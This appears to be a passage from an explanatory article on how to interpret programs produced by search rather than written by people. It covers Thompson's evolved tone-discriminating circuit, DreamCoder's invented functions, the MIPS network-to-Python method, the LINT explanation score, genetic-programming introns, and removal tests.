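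To find out which parts mattered, Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half of the cells and connections had any path to the output. He then had a program pick cells at random and hold their outputs constant, keeping each change if the circuit still worked as well. For some cells in one corner, holding any one constant had an effect too small for the program to detect, but holding all of them constant clearly made the circuit work less well. Thompson had to check these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. He also found cells that had no connection to the rest of the circuit, yet made it work less well when he held them constant.

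Researchers later explained more of the circuit. They drew it as a logic diagram with three parts and found that all activity stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. The input stays high for 500 microseconds if the tone is 1 kHz and for 50 microseconds if it is 10 kHz. The output settles on the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low again, so the circuit responds to how long the input was high, even though it seems inactive for almost all of that time.

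The researchers doubted this result, so they measured the chip's power consumption, routed internal signals to where they could observe them, and built a detector for very short pulses. All the evidence supported the result. A simulation of the circuit didn't work, and neither did a copy built from separate chips.

The researchers made progress by studying the circuit's first ancestor that responded to the tones. After each pulse, this ancestor oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. One part of the final circuit has similar oscillations, and the researchers could explain in detail how the other two parts turn them into a steady output. This also explained the disconnected cells, which lie on or beside wires where small delays matter. But the researchers never found out what stores the length of the pulse. Their best guess was a slow build-up of electric charge somewhere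 in the chip.

The explanation was incomplete but still useful. It showed that the circuit returns to the same stable state every time the input goes high, so it is unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of use. Brief tests during the search could not have shown this.

The unexplained part comes from physics that the 1,800 bits don't describe. The same bits worked less well on another chip of the same model, and heating or cooling the chip changed which frequencies it could tell apart. A synthesized program in a language with exact rules doesn't depend on physical effects that its code leaves out, but it could still lack a neat division into parts, as this circuit does.

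### Labelling DreamCoder's functions afterwards

DreamCoder's invented functions are much easier to read. Ellis and colleagues trained the system on half of a set of 160 line drawings. In the library it had built, they recognised functions that draw polygons, circles and spirals, and one that repeats any drawing around a central point. They ran the functions with different settings and displayed the results, so readers can check, for example, that the polygon function draws polygons.

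After the system trained on toy towers, its library contained functions for arches, staircases and bridges. After it trained on 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets, the library contained vector operations and a general form of the inverse-square law, which covers both gravity and electric force.

These labels probably describe behaviour correctly, but the people who chose them had also chosen the tasks. Someone who has trained a system on polygons and spirals knows what to look for in its library. The prediction test described earlier would be a stricter check if the readers had never seen the tasks.

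Grand and colleagues use a language model that labels functions in sequence and can refer back to its earlier labels. It correctly described how one drawing function changes an angle at each repetition, but then described a later function as doubling a length that stays constant. An analyst who names functions one by one could make the same mistake, and the error could spread to every function whose description depends on the mislabeled one.

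### Turning trained networks into Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which produces programs without learning from any human code. It works from examples of a task's inputs and outputs:

1. Train the smallest neural network that solves the task perfectly. The network reads a list one item at a time and updates a few internal numbers at each step.
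2. Rewrite the network in an equivalent but simpler form.
3. Group the internal numbers into clusters, and treat each cluster as a set of bits or whole numbers.
4. Look for short formulas that give the next values and the output, and put them into a Python template.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, the comparison model, solved 30, but 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved were ones that GPT-4 Turbo couldn't. One of its programs adds two binary numbers. Here it is with the original variable names and formulas, but with the surrounding Python put into words:

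```
start with a and b both 0
for each pair of digits, c from one number and d from the other:
    next_a = b ^ c ^ d
    next_b = b+c+d>1
    replace the old a and b with these new values
    output the new a
```

The variable names are just letters in alphabetical order. The inputs list the digits from right to left, and `^` between bits gives 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Adding 3 (binary 011) and 1 (binary 001) goes like this:

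| Step | `c` | `d` | `b` before | `a`, the output | `b` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output, read from right to left, is 100, which is binary for 4. Michaud and colleagues recognised this as the addition method children learn at school, with `b` as the digit to carry. They translated the program into Dafny, a language for checking proofs, and proved that it adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. There are only about a million such pairs, so one could also test them all.

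The name "carry" is as well supported here as a name can be when the program has no author. Reading `b` as a carry correctly predicts when it will be 1 and makes the whole program easy to understand. But someone had to recognise a familiar method to find this explanation.

Other outputs contain parts that look meaningful and aren't. The program for a running total starts with `a` at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs `-a + 884`. A reverse engineer who found 884 in a binary might search for it online, as analysts do with unusual constants. But any other number would work equally well, because it cancels out:

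$$-(884 - x_1 - x_2 - \dots - x_n) + 884 = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n$$

The number is a leftover from the way the network happened to store its total.

MIPS still relied heavily on people, who chose the tasks, the Python template and the operations that formulas could use, and left out tasks that the networks failed to learn. It found a program for adding in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7. It also failed on tasks about finding the most common number in a list, because the networks stored information in continuous values that don't form clusters. Later work has extended the idea to transformers, including the 2026 method described earlier, which extracts RASP programs from small ones.

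### Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the program

When researchers claim that a synthesized program is easy to understand, they often just print an example. Bashir (2024), in *LINT*, a thesis at the University of Alberta, proposes a way to measure it. One language model explains a program in ordinary language. Another sees only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. A third checks that the explanation isn't a set of step-by-step coding instructions, since the second model could otherwise just copy the program. The score measures how similarly the original and the rebuilt program behave. For a program that controls a player in a game, a simple version would be

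$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{situations in which both programs choose the same action}}{\text{situations tested}}$$

Bashir tried the method on standard programming problems and on programs that play MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. Automatic search produced some of the game programs, and human programmers wrote the others. She also made obfuscated versions, partly by adding useless code. More obfuscated programs tended to score lower, as they should on a measure of readability.

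This kind of score suits programs without authors because it needs no original names or comments. It also tests more than a label could, since a vague explanation isn't enough to rebuild the program. But if the first model recognises a famous algorithm and names it, the second can write it from memory, even if neither could have followed the code. The thesis discusses this problem under data contamination. Obfuscation also imperfectly reproduces the difficulty of code that came from a search. And like the prediction test for labels, the score measures only what a program does, so an explanation of `f31` could score perfectly without giving any reason for `f31` to exist.

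### What a part can be for

When nobody designed the code, asking what a part is for can mean asking what the search rewarded, what the part contributes to that reward, or what effect the part merely happens to have.

| | What the search rewarded | What one part contributes | An accidental effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | A large difference in voltage between the two tones | The disconnected cells adjust small delays | The output is high for 10 kHz and low for 1 kHz |
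| Tierra | No set goal; frequent copiers spread | The altered copying routine takes over parasites' processors | Parasites seem to help more kinds of program survive |
| Synthesized run-length decoder | Short programs that fit the examples | `f12` repeats a value | Whatever it returns for a negative run length |

Readers can easily mistake the accidental effects for purposes. Thompson's search scored circuits the same way whichever tone gave the high voltage, and earlier in the search the best circuits had the opposite response to the finished one. Someone who saw only the finished circuit might conclude that it was built to detect 10 kHz tones.

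In Tierra, Ray started a population with 20 sizes of program and no mutations. After 30 million instructions, only eight sizes were left. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 were left, including the parasite's. This was a single comparison, but even if the effect is real, preserving variety is not why the parasites spread.

A search can also reward something other than what its designer wanted. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell tones apart. With the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ both set to 1, circuits that simply connected the input to the output scored points because of small quirks in the voltage measurement, and the search got stuck on them. He had to adjust the constants until such circuits scored zero. A reader with only the score and the finished circuit could not have reliably recovered his intent.

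### Code that does nothing

Reverse engineers who try to think as the programmer did assume that each part of a program has a reason. This assumption often fails for genetic programming, which evolves programs by making random changes and swapping pieces between them. The results often contain code such as `x + (y - y)`, or a branch that runs only when a number is less than itself. Researchers call such pieces introns, after the stretches of genes that cells cut out before making a protein. If the score used to select programs has no penalty for length, the programs tend to fill up with introns.

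One explanation is that introns protect the code around them. Suppose a program has 20 symbols that all affect its output, and each offspring is a copy with one symbol replaced at random. The replacement will always change a symbol that affects the output. If the program also has 80 useless symbols, the chance of that falls to one in five, so more of its offspring will score as well as it did. Another explanation is that many more long programs than short ones have any given behaviour, so a random search finds more of the long ones.

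If the first explanation is right, useless code can exist for a reason even though it does nothing in the program that contains it. Removing it would leave the program's score unchanged, though the program's descendants might do worse. A reader who wants to use or repair the program can ignore this code, but only after discovering that it does nothing. Language models may also have trouble recognizing useless code, since scores in Bashir's tests fell when she added it.

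### Testing by removal

Thompson's method of fixing cells one at a time needs no designer to consult. For a program $P$ with score $S$, the contribution of a part $p$ is

$$C(p) = S(P) - S(P \text{ without } p)$$

Ray did something similar when he cut his original program into two overlapping pieces, of 46 and 64 instructions. One lacked the copying routine, and the other lacked the loop that calls it. Neither piece could reproduce alone, but they could when he put them together. The test would have had the same outcome if nobody had written the program.

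Removal can mislead when parts depend on each other. In the running-total program, changing only one of the two 884s to 0 makes every output wrong by 884, so both numbers seem essential. Yet changing both to 0 has no effect.

A MIPS program that should output 1 only when both of its input bits are 1 contains a subtler case. Python's `c and d` would be enough. The program instead keeps two variables, and regrouping its long formula without changing its behaviour gives:

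```
next_a = (c and d) or (b and not a and c != d)
next_b = (c == d)
output = next_a and next_b
```

The second half of the first line sometimes sets `a` to 1 when the input bits differ. That would be a mistake, but `b` is then 0, so the output is still correct. The results of removing parts are as follows:

| Change | Is the output always correct? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Delete `(b and not a and c != d)` | Yes |
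| Keep `b` at 1 | No |
| Make both changes | Yes |

So the program needs `b`, but only to correct an error caused by code it doesn't need. An analyst who tested only `b` would correctly conclude that it contributes to the score, and might then look for a sensible purpose that doesn't exist. Testing parts together would reveal this, but the number of combinations doubles with each extra part. There are about a million for 20 functions, and nobody could try them all for 1,000.

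The effect of removing an invented function depends on what replaces it. If someone deletes `f31` without replacing it, the decoder stops working. If they instead write out its definition wherever the program calls it, the program's length changes but its behaviour doesn't. In the earlier example of an eight-symbol fragment that occurs in ten solutions, the function saves 62 symbols. That saving is its exact contribution to the score that put it in the library, but it is almost no help for understanding how to use the function, and a list of the ten tasks would be more useful.

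One can also remove a whole library and see how well the search does without it. Grand and colleagues gave the same search program different libraries, the same amount of time, and no help from a language model:

| Library | String-editing tasks solved (%) | Drawing tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting functions only | 22 | 1 |
| With functions invented by a version of DreamCoder | 42 | 31 |
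| With functions invented by LILO | 64 | 41 |

The invented functions help with tasks outside the training set, which shows that they are useful to the search but not that a person can understand them.

### Whether short, reusable code is meaningful anyway

Some researchers would object that introns and stray constants come from searches that don't penalize length enough. Ellis and colleagues expect the functions in a library like DreamCoder's to be understandable because the system keeps only code that shortens many solutions. Human programmers create functions for much the same reason.

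DreamCoder often rediscovers functions that programmers already use. In one example, after writing a program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number, it found a way to rewrite both so that they shared a fragment, `map`. In another experiment, it started with little more than the basic operations of 1959 Lisp and 20 beginners' exercises. It invented `fold` and its opposite, `unfold`, which builds a list up, and defined its other list functions from these two. Computer scientists had already shown that this was possible. Such rediscoveries are unlikely to be luck, and they suggest that some functions are natural ways to divide up a problem, whoever or whatever is solving it.

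Pressure to reuse code probably affects readability more than pressure to be short. Tierra rewarded short programs in many runs, and the smallest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the original, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger. But some of its programs saved space in ways that made them harder to read. One 61-instruction type used markers of three symbols instead of four, which left only eight possible markers, so some had to do two jobs. It also relied on a similar program next to it in memory to pass control back to its beginning, so no one could understand it by reading it alone.

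A function that works in ten different tasks can't depend so heavily on its surroundings, though it may still serve unrelated purposes. A function that squares a number might help compute areas in some tasks and measure the size of errors in others.

The tasks may also explain much of the success. DreamCoder's most recognisable functions came from polygons, towers, list exercises and physics formulas, which people had already organised into named concepts. A fairer test would be to train the same system on data for which people have no established vocabulary, and then ask readers who hadn't seen the tasks to predict what its functions do. If they did about as well as they do with polygons, the pressure towards reuse would explain most of the success.
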